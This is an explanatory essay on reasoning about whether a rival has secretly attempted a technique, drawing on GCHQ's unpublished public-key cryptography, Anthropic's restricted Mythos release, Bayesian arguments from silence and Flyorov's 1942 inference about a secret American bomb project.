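# Has a rival already tried it? Reasoning about unreported attempts and unverified records

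## Why can a capability shown by one developer remain unknown to others?

Competing research groups seldom know everything the others have tried. A company, university laboratory or government agency can test a technique without telling outsiders. Any such test is an *attempt*, whether it succeeds, fails or does harm. Outsiders usually cannot look up whether a particular rival has made an attempt, so they have to estimate the probability from partial evidence. The estimate matters most when the technique is risky. A group that believes a competitor has already run the experiment safely may be more willing to run it too, and a group that believes it is the first may be about to repeat a failure that another group kept secret.

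Public-key cryptography is an unusually well documented case. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out its main ideas between 1970 and 1976. American academics independently reached the same ideas and published them from 1976 onwards. The public learned of the British work in December 1997.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Before this work, two parties who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first. That was expensive. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes banks sending vetted riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases. James Ellis, who had joined GCHQ's communications security group in 1965, thought the need for a shared secret was obvious, as did his colleagues. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had a reason to look for a way around it, because that seemed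 clearly impossible.

An anonymous wartime report from Bell Telephone changed Ellis's mind. It described a proposed scheme in which the person receiving a telephone call would add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, which no one else could do. Because the receiver took part in the scrambling, no key had to be exchanged. Ellis asked whether ordinary encipherment could work the same way and found a proof within minutes, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build. In January 1970 he set out the proof in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, a report marked SECRET. He claimed only that a solution existed in theory, and left open whether anyone could devise a practical system.

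Clifford Cocks found a method of non-secret encryption overnight in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes how it works. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Someone who knows P and Q can undo this quickly. With P = 5 and Q = 7, for example, N is 35 and the message 12 is sent as 3. The receiver finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by Q − 1 (here P′ = 5), then raises 3 to the power P′ and divides by 7, which leaves a remainder of 5. The same steps with the primes swapped give a remainder of 2 on division by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both remainders is 12. An eavesdropper has to factorise N, which is easy for 35 but, as far as anyone at GCHQ could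 tell, hopeless for a very large number.

Malcolm Williamson's first scheme took a different approach and needed three transmissions for each message. He described it in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) describes his later, simpler version. Both parties know a base number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, the other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ, and each raises the number they receive to their own secret power. Both now have xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key. The arithmetic takes place in a finite number system, where working back from xᵃ to a is very hard.

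Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, then published equivalent work without knowing any of this.

| Result | Internal GCHQ paper | Open publication |
|---|---|---|
| Secret messages do not require a previously shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
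| Agreeing a key by exchanging powers | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

Ellis points out that Cocks's method is a special case of the MIT method, RSA (named after its inventors' initials), which does not require the sender's exponent to equal N. But GCHQ was not ahead on everything. Ellis says nobody in the closed community had anticipated the scheme that Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977, which was based on a different mathematical puzzle, the knapsack problem.

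GCHQ nearly made this story public in 1987. According to Singh, it decided not to when a retired intelligence officer, Peter Wright, published his embarrassing memoir *Spycatcher*. In December 1997, after Ellis had died on 25 November, GCHQ put his history on the internet. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, dates the release to 1 December, but Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, gives 16 December, the same date as Blaze's message *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), which alerted other cryptographers to the paper.

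### From an idea to outside knowledge

People who ask whether a rival "has" a technique tend to conflate five separate facts: somebody there thought of it, somebody tried it, it worked, somebody recorded it, and a particular outsider found out. The British case shows how knowledge can stop at each of these points, often without anyone ordering secrecy.

An idea can stay unknown because nobody pursues it. Bell's noise trick had obvious practical drawbacks, and it sat unused in a 1944 report until Ellis came across it in the 1960s. Ellis's own idea was nearly neglected too. Some colleagues thought it "crazy", Cocks told the mathematics magazine Chalkdust in *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*.

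In the years between Ellis's proof and Cocks's method, people at GCHQ looked for a practical scheme and found flaws in each candidate. Cocks told Chalkdust that he had not realised how many people had worked on the problem before him. Knowing about these failed attempts could have saved a rival months, but the published histories hardly mention who made them or what went wrong.

An outsider asking whether a rival has tried something also has to specify what kind of attempt they mean. GCHQ devised methods on paper and costed the equipment, then decided it would be too slow and too expensive to build. In 1976, British intelligence had therefore worked out the mathematics but had not built a working system.

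Even the inventors were unsure that the method worked. In his note of August 1976, Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove the method was secure. He also guessed at the timings, estimating that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Campbell blames the closed setting, arguing that an academic with the same doubts could have consulted the best mathematicians anywhere, and concludes that GCHQ never understood what it had. Cocks gives a less damning explanation, that the objection to the method's cost was correct for 1970s hardware. The two accounts are compatible, since Cocks himself says he did not foresee where the technology would go.

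Records are written after the events they describe and can mislead readers about them. By Ellis's account, Williamson thought of the key exchange well before he wrote it up, so the released papers don't mention it before August 1976. In the meantime, Ellis had explained the method to colleagues so often that many of them credited him with it. In 1999 the historian Judith Field also complained to Campbell that the agency had released only retyped versions of the papers, which it could have altered. This is less of a concern now because a scan of Ellis's 1970 report, with its SECRET stamps, is public. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's short history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), also cites an NSA memorandum of October 1976 in which the official Andrew Arenth refers to Williamson's 1974 paper.

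That memorandum also shows that the work had reached an allied agency by 1976. But it did not reach everyone who could have used it. A leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms control treaties told Campbell that he first heard of digital signatures, an offshoot of public-key methods, from *Scientific American*. Information moved just as poorly in the other direction. Cocks learned of the MIT work from the same magazine.

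Having the answer did not make GCHQ a good judge of its rivals either. In July 1976 Ellis reviewed Diffie and Hellman's first paper and wrote that they had little idea how to make the concept practical. According to Bomgardner, they found a practical method a month later.

### Known to whom?

"Known" therefore always means known to particular people. In 1982 Ellis, some of his colleagues and people at the NSA knew about the British discovery, but the public did not. Diffie was in between, because he had heard that Admiral Bobby Inman, while director of the NSA, claimed in a speech that the NSA itself had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has substantiated this, and Campbell suspects that Inman had been badly briefed about the British work. Inman's statement is an *unverified claim*, a public claim of a result that nobody independent has checked. It was probably wrong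 about who made the discovery but right that a secret discovery existed.

Diffie went to Cheltenham that year, took Ellis to a pub and asked him how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for public-key cryptography. Ellis answered, "that is what you did. Who said I did?", according to Bomgardner, who recounts the exchange from Ellis's classified memo. The papers that would have settled the matter were a *sealed record*, meaning one that outsiders know or believe exists but may not read. The term did leak out, though. When Blaze read Ellis's history in 1997, he remarked that he had occasionally heard intelligence people say "non-secret encryption". The phrase was a *trace*, meaning indirect evidence of an unannounced attempt.

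Nobody designed this patchwork of knowledge. AI developers now create similar ones on purpose, by giving a model to chosen organisations before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. What a person could know about it depended on where that person stood:

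- **Staff.** Anthropic opened an early version to internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The public announcement came six weeks later, on 7 April.
- **Partners.** In the announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company named eleven partner organisations and mentioned over forty more without naming them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. By June there were about 150 more organisations to add, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) records.
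- **Governments and regulators.** Anthropic briefed US officials before the announcement and the NSA got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Britain was soon running its own tests while European authorities had almost no view of the system, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission asked for access for weeks and did not get it, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Only around the start of June did Anthropic agree to admit an EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, on the account of unnamed people in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).
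- **Rivals.** Google, which builds competing models, was one of the named partners. A rival outside the programme had to rely on what Anthropic published.
- **The public.** General customers never got this model. The arrangement has continued with its successors: Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers that model to vetted organisations only, and the same underlying model, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses, goes on general sale as Claude Fable 5.2. Someone who tests Fable and finds it unhelpful at hacking has learned about the safeguards and very little about the model.

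Unlike GCHQ, Anthropic made Mythos Preview's capability public, but most people had no means to check it. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and described a few that software maintainers had already repaired. For many of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. Once Anthropic reveals the text, anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and therefore existed in April. The details stay secret until then, but the date is much harder to dispute than the dates on GCHQ's retyped papers.

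A developer can also reveal a capability without revealing the technique behind it. In the system card, Anthropic describes the training only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of data followed by further training towards the intended character. A competitor could read all of it and still not know which training methods Anthropic had tried, or which had failed. Other developers may also have a capability that only one has announced. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, got eight much smaller models to detect one of the bugs that Anthropic had showcased. Detecting one known bug is far easier than finding thousands without guidance, but the result suggests that other developers may already have had part of the ability and never tested for it.

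An outsider has to start reasoning before considering any of these clues. Suppose a university cryptographer in 1982 wonders whether an intelligence agency discovered public-key methods first. She needs a *prior*, the probability she gives the claim before counting evidence such as Inman's speech. She can base it on a *base rate*, which is how often something happens across a class of comparable cases. Here, that is the share of cryptographic methods published by academics that an agency had already found. The British papers would have given her a few data points, with the knapsack scheme counting against earlier discovery, but GCHQ still kept them secret in 1982. She would have had to guess the base rate, then adjust for Inman's claim, Ellis's evasions, and the absence of any announcement. That absence should lower her estimate only to the extent that she would have expected an announcement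 if the work existed. Any group with a secretive competitor faces the same problem when it estimates how likely the rival is to have tried a technique, given what outsiders can and cannot see.

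## What does silence show about whether something was tried?

By 1982, no agency had officially announced that it found public-key methods before the academics did. How much this silence should have lowered the university cryptographer's estimate that a rival had tried depends mostly on the *reporting probability*, the chance that she would have known of a rival's attempt by then if there had been one. Silence is strong evidence against an attempt if she puts that probability near 1, but almost no evidence if she puts it near 0, however long the silence has lasted.

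### The basic calculation

Write p for the prior and r for the reporting probability. An outsider may hear nothing because the rival made an attempt that stayed hidden, which has probability p(1 − r), or because the rival made no attempt, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pr, the total probability of silence. The probability of an attempt, given that the outsider has heard nothing, is the share of that total that comes from hidden attempts:

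P(attempt | silence) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose p is 0.4, so that 40 of 100 rivals in the same position made an attempt. If r is 0.3, outsiders learn of 12 of those attempts. That leaves 88 silent rivals, 28 of whom made an attempt, so the probability that any one of them did is 28/88, or 0.32. If r is 0.9, outsiders learn of 36 attempts. Of the 64 silent rivals, 4 made an attempt, so the probability is 0.06.

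The same calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Silence has probability 1 − r if there was an attempt and probability 1 if there wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − r, and the outsider multiplies her prior odds by it. If r is 0.3, odds of 2 to 3 (a probability of 0.4) become 1.4 to 3. Silence can bring a prior of 0.4 below 0.05 only if r is above about 0.92, and few outsiders know a secretive rival well enough to defend a figure that high.

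Often the outsider doesn't know r. Suppose she thinks the rival is equally likely to be open, with r at 0.9, or secretive, with r at 0.3. She should average the two values of r to get 0.6 and then apply the formula, which gives 0.21. Applying the formula to each value and averaging the results gives 0.19, which is slightly too low. It ignores that a secretive rival is more likely to be silent, which makes silence some evidence that the rival is secretive.

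The formula also assumes that nobody reports attempts that never took place. Admiral Inman's speech about the NSA is a reminder that people do make claims they cannot back up. If a false report has probability f, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − r)/(1 − f). With r at 0.3 and f at 0.05, the probability of an attempt is 0.33 instead of 0.32, so an outsider can usually ignore the correction unless false claims are common in the field.

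### When outsiders hear about successes but not failures

So far r has been the same for every attempt, but a group that gets a technique to work usually has more reason to talk about it than a group that fails. We'll keep the prior at 0.4 and assume that a quarter of attempts succeed and that outsiders hear of 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures.

| What the rival did | Probability before silence | Probability of this together with silence | Probability after silence |
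|---|---|---|---|
| Tried and succeeded | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Tried and failed | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Never tried | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Each figure in the last column is the figure before it divided by 0.89, the total probability of silence. The probability that the rival tried falls only from 0.40 to 0.33, while the probability that it tried and succeeded falls from 0.10 to 0.02. On these numbers, silence is strong evidence that the rival has not succeeded but weak evidence that it has not tried. People who say "nobody has done this" often confuse the two claims.

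Silence even raises the probability of a failed attempt slightly, from 0.300 to 0.303, because it raises the probability of any outcome that leads to silence more often than average. In this example, failed attempts lead to silence 90% of the time, and the average across all three rows, weighted by their probabilities, is 89%.

It also follows that 27 out of every 29 hidden attempts are *dead ends*, lines of work that a group tried and found not to succeed. The candidate schemes that people at GCHQ examined and rejected between 1970 and 1973 are typical. This is a problem for a group deciding whether to run a risky experiment, because most of the results it can't see are failures that would have served as warnings.

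None of this holds if successes are easier to hide than failures. GCHQ kept its success secret for 24 years, while a failure that injures someone or destroys a building can be hard to conceal. If the two reporting rates are swapped, so that outsiders hear about 10% of successes and 80% of failures, silence lowers the probability of an attempt to 0.20 but raises the probability of a successful one from 0.10 to 0.12. Before drawing any conclusion about success, the outsider therefore has to ask which outcomes she would have heard about.

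### How long the silence has lasted

News takes time to travel, so r should grow with the *reporting lag*, the time between an attempt and the moment when outsiders learn of it. A simple model is r(t) = 0.6(1 − exp(−t/6)), where t is the number of months since the supposed attempt. The 0.6 means that outsiders eventually hear about 60% of attempts. The 6 means that, for those attempts, the average lag is six months. Both numbers are only illustrative. Starting again from a prior of 0.4:

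| Months since the supposed attempt | Reporting probability so far | Probability of an attempt after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.21 |

A month of silence is almost no evidence that a rival hasn't tried something. A year is considerably stronger evidence, but a second year adds very little because most of the news that would ever come out would already be out. The estimated probability that the rival tried it never falls below 0.21, however long the outsider waits, because under this model 40% of attempts stay secret for good.

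The table assumes that the outsider knows when the attempt would have taken place, and usually she doesn't. If the rival was equally likely to have made it at any time in the past twelve months, it may be too recent for anyone to have heard about it. Averaging r over the year gives 0.34, so a year of silence lowers the estimate only to 0.31, instead of 0.24.

She also has to avoid counting the same silence twice. If she has already lowered her estimate after eleven quiet months, she should lower it only slightly more after the twelfth, to account for news that would have arrived in that month.

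### When is an argument from silence any good?

Historians reason this way when they infer that something did not happen because no surviving text mentions it. They call this an argument from silence and generally think poorly of it, although Vinzent points out in *The Argument from Silence in Religio-Historical Research* that it is more widespread than its users admit.

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) sets out the conditions John Lange gave in 1966 for a sound argument from silence. They are that a surviving document doesn't mention the event, that its author meant to list every event of that kind, and that the author could not have overlooked this one. A railway timetable nearly meets these conditions, but a company's research blog does not, because nobody writes one to list every experiment the company ran. In the terms used above, these are cases where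 r is close to 1. Even in these cases, Lange held that such arguments are only suggestive, and he hoped that a historian and a probability logician would one day work out guidelines together.

The conditions can easily seem to hold when they don't. The dictionary of argumentation at ICAR, a French research laboratory, quotes the Abbé Grégoire, who argued that crusaders gathering at Metz had spared the city's Jews. His reason was that Metz had historians at the time and none of them recorded an outrage. The dictionary says such an argument is much stronger if the chroniclers are known to have regularly recorded events of that kind. Grégoire showed only that there were people who could have recorded an attack, but his argument also depends on whether they would have thought it worth recording.

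*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the familiar motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false under fairly mild assumptions. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used the motto in 2002 about the failure of UN inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens's proof starts with an observation that is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Failing to make that observation must then be more likely if the hypothesis is false, so the failure lowers the probability of the hypothesis. In the notation used here, silence lowers the probability of an attempt whenever r is even slightly greater than f.

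Stephens needs three assumptions, and each one corresponds to a mistake an outsider could make about a rival:

- **Uncertainty.** The person must not already be certain that the hypothesis is true, because then no evidence could change her mind.
- **Genuine evidence.** The observation really must be more likely if the hypothesis is true. This fails if nobody looked. Someone who never checks the snow around a cabin won't see bear tracks whether or not a bear came by, so their absence from her experience is worth nothing.
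- **Total evidence.** She must use everything she knows. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is no longer evidence against a bear. An outsider who knows that a rival stops its staff from publishing is in the same position.

Stephens acknowledges that his proof shows only the direction of the change, not its size, and that other evidence may outweigh it. A reader could accept his whole argument and still not know whether a rival's silence should lower her estimate from 0.40 to 0.39 or to 0.04.

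Duncan points out that Bayes's theorem cannot produce numbers unless someone puts numbers in. In historical cases, he thinks the relevant probability can only be judged qualitatively, by an expert who knows how reliable similar evidence has been. His main example is the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark leads Holmes to conclude that the dog knew the horse thief. Duncan notes that Holmes never ruled out other explanations. The dog could have been asleep or drugged, or someone could have fed it. The witnesses could have missed the barking or lied. Duncan says nobody in the story raises these possibilities because they defer to Holmes's authority.

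He is right that the formula cannot supply its own inputs. But the Holmes example seems to support writing down even a rough reporting probability. Someone who had to estimate how often this dog barks at strangers, and how often the people in the house would notice, would have found the gaps that Holmes's audience missed. Those gaps are harder to see in an expert's overall verdict.

### "If that were true I would have heard about it by now"

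The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used this everyday remark as the title of a 2011 essay. He thinks that people who reason this way are sometimes entitled to their conclusion, and in his book *Relying on Others* (2010) he gave five conditions that are together enough for knowledge when the belief is also true. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, take over his account and modify it. Put in terms of a secretive rival, the conditions are roughly these:

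- There is some source, such as a trade press or a regulator, that follows what the rival does.
- That source would reliably find out about an attempt and report it.
- Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
- The outsider has in fact come across no such report.
- She would have come across it if it existed.

The reporting probability combines most of this list. The existence and reliability of the source set its maximum, which was 0.6 in the model above, and the time elapsed determines how much of that maximum has been reached. It is easy to forget the condition that one would come across the report, since a fact can be in print and still be unknown to an outsider who doesn't read that journal or that language. Pedersen and Kallestrup also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that news has to spread beyond whoever first picked it up. The NSA's knowledge of GCHQ's discovery, for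 example, didn't inform outsiders.

Pedersen and Kallestrup call the combination of source, reliability and time "epistemic coverage". They argue that when a person has it, then for a high proportion of claims in the area, her source gives her evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. So if she lacks enough evidence to justify believing a claim, that lack is enough evidence to justify disbelieving it. Stephens's proof justifies only slightly lowering one's confidence in a claim, whenever r is above f. Pedersen and Kallestrup's conclusion is much stronger, but it holds in far fewer cases because it requires r to be very high and false reports to be rare.

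Most people have coverage that good for the death of a head of state, though even there it isn't perfect. In December 2012, *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online while he was still alive. Hardly anyone has such coverage of a competitor's internal experiments. An outsider who says she would have heard about a rival's attempt is claiming to have a source inside or close to the rival, and she should be able to name it.

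### How people weigh a source's silence in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people reason about missing evidence in roughly this way. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) starts with a comparison to medical tests. If a test catches 60% of toxic drugs and clears 90% of safe ones, and a drug is equally likely to be either, a positive result makes it 86% likely that the drug is toxic. A negative result makes it only 69% likely that the drug is safe. Negative evidence is still usable, but it is weaker as long as the test is better at clearing safe drugs than at catching toxic ones. Similarly, an announcement is stronger evidence that a group did something than silence is that it didn't, because groups rarely announce things they haven't done and often fail to announce things they have.

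In the first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues in which one character tries to convince another of a claim, such as that privatising public transport is beneficial. They rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Arguments for a positive claim averaged 4.53 and arguments for the corresponding negative claim averaged 4.27. The source's reliability mattered far more, with arguments from reliable sources averaging 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. This is only indirect evidence about silence, since the sources in these dialogues spoke.

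The second experiment is closer to the question here. Another 72 students judged whether two countries had a secret treaty, given what a newspaper archive did or did not contain, and made similar judgements from a library catalogue, a train timetable and a patient's hospital notes. Some participants learned that the source did not say the thing existed. Others learned that the source did not say it *didn't* exist, and had to judge whether it therefore did. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this second inference with a staff picnic. If the organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming, that is weak evidence that he is coming when nobody has replied yet, but strong evidence when everyone else has. Similarly, the fact that a company "hasn't denied" trying something is evidence that it did only if the company usually denies false rumours.

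Participants always found a positive statement more convincing than either kind of missing statement, but how much more depended on the source. For the library, a missing denial convinced people that the claim was true (average 6.16) more than a missing confirmation convinced them that it was false (4.0). For the secret treaty, there was no significant difference. Hahn and colleagues also report that ratings for the "hasn't denied it" arguments averaged 3.36, significantly above zero. Ratings couldn't fall below zero, so the variation between sources is better evidence that people adjust for how complete a record is.

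In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) studied what people infer when a source with its own interests, as a rival has, ignores a direct question. Their model assumes that a strongly biased source says what it wants others to believe if it thinks that is true. If it thinks the opposite, it lies when lying would do it little harm and stays silent when lying would do it serious harm. An observer can therefore guess from its silence that the truth is inconvenient. A source that knows nothing also stays silent, so the inference is weaker when the source is poorly informed.

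In the first study, 325 British participants read eight versions of a story about a politician who ignores a question about a recent tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament with no connection to the finance department. The question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reform had made the nation richer, which the politician would have liked to confirm, or whether it had worsened the nation's debt, which the politician would have liked to deny. Silence made people think the reform had failed, whichever question the politician ignored. The effect was stronger for the minister and stronger in parliament.

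A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased, well informed and constrained each politician would be, and the model used these estimates to predict the main group's answers. The model accounted for 98% of the variation between the eight average ratings. That is an impressive fit, but to the averages rather than to each person's judgments.

The model's predictions held only partly in the other study. In it, 185 people judged whether an office worker, Carl, had committed some offence, after hearing that his colleague Keith had said nothing when asked. When Keith was Carl's friend, participants counted his silence against Carl in the way the model predicts. When Keith was Carl's enemy, the model predicts that his silence would help Carl most if Keith worked with him every day and was answering an official inquiry. Participants instead thought it helped Carl more if Keith rarely saw him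 and was at a party. Young and colleagues suspect that participants expected people to avoid getting any colleague into trouble, but no version of the model they tried produced the observed pattern. The study also lost nearly half of its planned ratings because a programming error removed some participants at random.

These studies measure whether people's conclusions fit their own assumptions. They can't show whether those conclusions are correct, because the stories had no right answer. Still, the model suggests that it is sensible to ask what a silent rival would have said if the truth were convenient. If a firm would love to boast about a working technique but is silent when a reporter asks about it, it probably doesn't have one. But silence makes an experiment look more likely when the firm was asked whether it ran one and would be embarrassed to say yes.

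Young and colleagues add an exception for sources with an overriding reason not to speak, such as a court case. James Ellis had such a reason when Diffie questioned him in the pub in 1982. His secrecy obligations would have led him to deflect questions about GCHQ's work whatever the answer was, so his evasion alone was weak evidence. To learn from a refusal to comment, one has to know whether the same person also refuses when there is nothing to hide.

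### When silence makes an attempt more likely

In the basic formula, silence can never raise the probability of an attempt, because the formula assumes that a rival with nothing to hide is always silent. But many research groups publish constantly about harmless work and stop when the work becomes sensitive, so their silence can raise the probability.

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (often spelled Flerov) noticed a silence of this kind. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without an outside trigger. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he was training as an engineer for work on bombers and trying to persuade his colleagues that the country should restart its nuclear research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he sent his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov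 pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb, but got no reply. Then he found that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, as The New York Review of Books recounts in its 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

Some invented numbers show why the inference was reasonable. Suppose Flyorov had initially put the probability of a secret American bomb project at 0.2. Suppose papers would stop appearing with probability 0.9 if there was a project, because the government would want secrecy, and with probability 0.1 if there wasn't. Silence is then nine times as likely with a project as without one, so observing it raises the probability of a project from 0.2 to 0.69.

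To infer anything from a gap in publication, a reader must know how often papers used to appear. If fission papers had been coming out independently at an average of two a month, the chance of an empty three months would be e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. If they had been coming out twice a year, the chance would be about 61%, and three quiet months would mean little. Papers tend to come in bursts, so long gaps are somewhat more common than this calculation implies. Flyorov was well placed to judge the gap because he worked in the field and knew how much interest the discovery of fission had caused in 1939.

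He also had to rule out more ordinary explanations. The obvious one in wartime was that physicists might have stopped publishing on fission because they had gone to work on something else. If there was a 50% chance that this alone would have stopped the papers, the 0.1 in the calculation becomes 0.5, and the probability of a secret project rises only to 0.31. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to check neighbouring subjects. A general shift to war work should reduce the number of papers across physics, whereas secrecy about a bomb should remove papers on fission in particular.

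Without this check, the same inference would have been wrong about the Soviet Union. Soviet nuclear research largely stopped in 1941 because the state drafted scientists or moved them to more urgent work such as radar, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Wilson Center says Stalin started only a small weapons programme, in late 1942 or early 1943. An American who noticed at the start of 1942 that Soviet fission papers had stopped appearing, and reasoned as Flyorov did, would have inferred a bomb programme that did not yet exist.

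The lack of any American response to Flyorov and Petrzhak's 1940 paper may also have influenced the Soviets. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, quotes a claim that this silence helped convince them that the Americans were building a bomb. The blog's own explanation is that Americans had little wish to reply because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939. That would explain why Americans ignored a Soviet paper, but not why American journals dropped the subject altogether, so the observation behind the letter to Stalin was better evidence.

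At best, Flyorov could infer from the silence only that an attempt was under way. When he wrote his letter in April 1942, nobody on either side knew whether a bomb would work. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did not run its first reactor until that December.

It's also doubtful that Flyorov's reasoning made much difference. The museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. *Bomb Geographies* says Soviet intelligence had been reporting on British and American efforts since shortly after the invasion of June 1941. Soviet intelligence also obtained a copy of the Maud report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. That was far more direct evidence than missing papers. Flyorov's inference is famous partly because it turned out to be correct, and there is no comparable record of people who noticed a gap in a journal, suspected a secret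 project and were wrong.

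## How likely is it that a rival had the same idea?

Silence can only adjust a prior, and the priors used so far were invented numbers such as 0.4. An outsider with a real rival in mind can do better by splitting the question into parts that she can research separately. A rival makes an attempt only if it has the idea, is able to test it and is willing to test it, so:

P(attempt) = P(idea) × P(able, given the idea) × P(willing, given the idea and the ability)

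### Building the prior from three parts

Suppose a university laboratory has thought of a risky way to train AI models and wonders whether a particular company has already tried it. The laboratory puts the chance that the company has had the idea at 0.8, the chance that it could then run a test at 0.7, and the chance that it would go ahead at 0.3. The prior probability that the company has tried it is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.17. Hearing nothing lowers this to 0.12 if the laboratory had a 0.3 chance of hearing about an attempt, and to 0.02 if that chance was 0.9.

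The best evidence that a rival had the same idea is a published precursor. For example, researchers have published versions of recurrent depth, a model design that passes data through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. A serious competitor has almost certainly come across that idea, whether or not anyone there would have thought of it independently. If nothing has been published, an outsider has to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the rival employs people who work on related problems.

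A rival's ability to test an idea depends on its staff, equipment, data and money, and on the size of the test. A company that can't afford to train a large model with a new technique may easily afford to train a small one. An outsider wondering about GCHQ in the 1970s would have needed separate estimates of its ability to work out public-key methods on paper and its ability to build them.

A rival's willingness to use the technique is usually the hardest part to judge. It may depend on the rival's stated policy, its history of keeping or breaking such policies, and its legal and contractual obligations. But a rival can also be unwilling simply because it has better uses for its staff, and an outsider who thinks only about danger and ethics will miss this.

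In the example, willingness is also the number most worth researching. If the laboratory became certain that the company had the idea, the prior would rise only from 0.17 to 0.21. If willingness could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the prior could range from 0.06 to 0.34.

The word "given" in the formula matters because the steps may be related. If half of all rivals have both the idea and the means to test it, and the other half have neither, the probability that a rival has both is 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25, which is too low because every rival with the idea also has the means. The error grows with the number of steps. Multiplying six steps at 0.8 each gives 0.26, which may look like a finding about the rival but comes mostly from treating related steps as independent.

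### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

Base rates can help check these guesses. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases of *independent discovery*, in which two or more people reached the same result without learning it from each other. Famous examples include Newton and Leibniz on calculus, Darwin and Wallace on natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. Robert Merton, another sociologist, called such cases "multiples" and argued in the early 1960s that they are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would also have been multiples if a second scientist had not dropped the work after seeing the first one's paper.

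A list like this can't show how often duplication happens, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. It also favours famous discoveries, whose histories people have studied closely. Both problems make duplication look too common. But the list also omits duplicates that nobody noticed, which makes duplication look too rare. No list compiled before 1997 could have included GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography, and a group that quietly abandons a project leaves nothing for a historian to find. It is therefore unclear whether the list overstates or understates duplication overall.

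### What happens when researchers count every discovery

*How common is independent discovery?*, a review by the economist Matt Clancy in New Things Under the Sun, collects studies that look for duplicates within a whole population of results. In one of the earliest, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. About 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. The two figures are compatible because a scientist can work on many projects over a long career.

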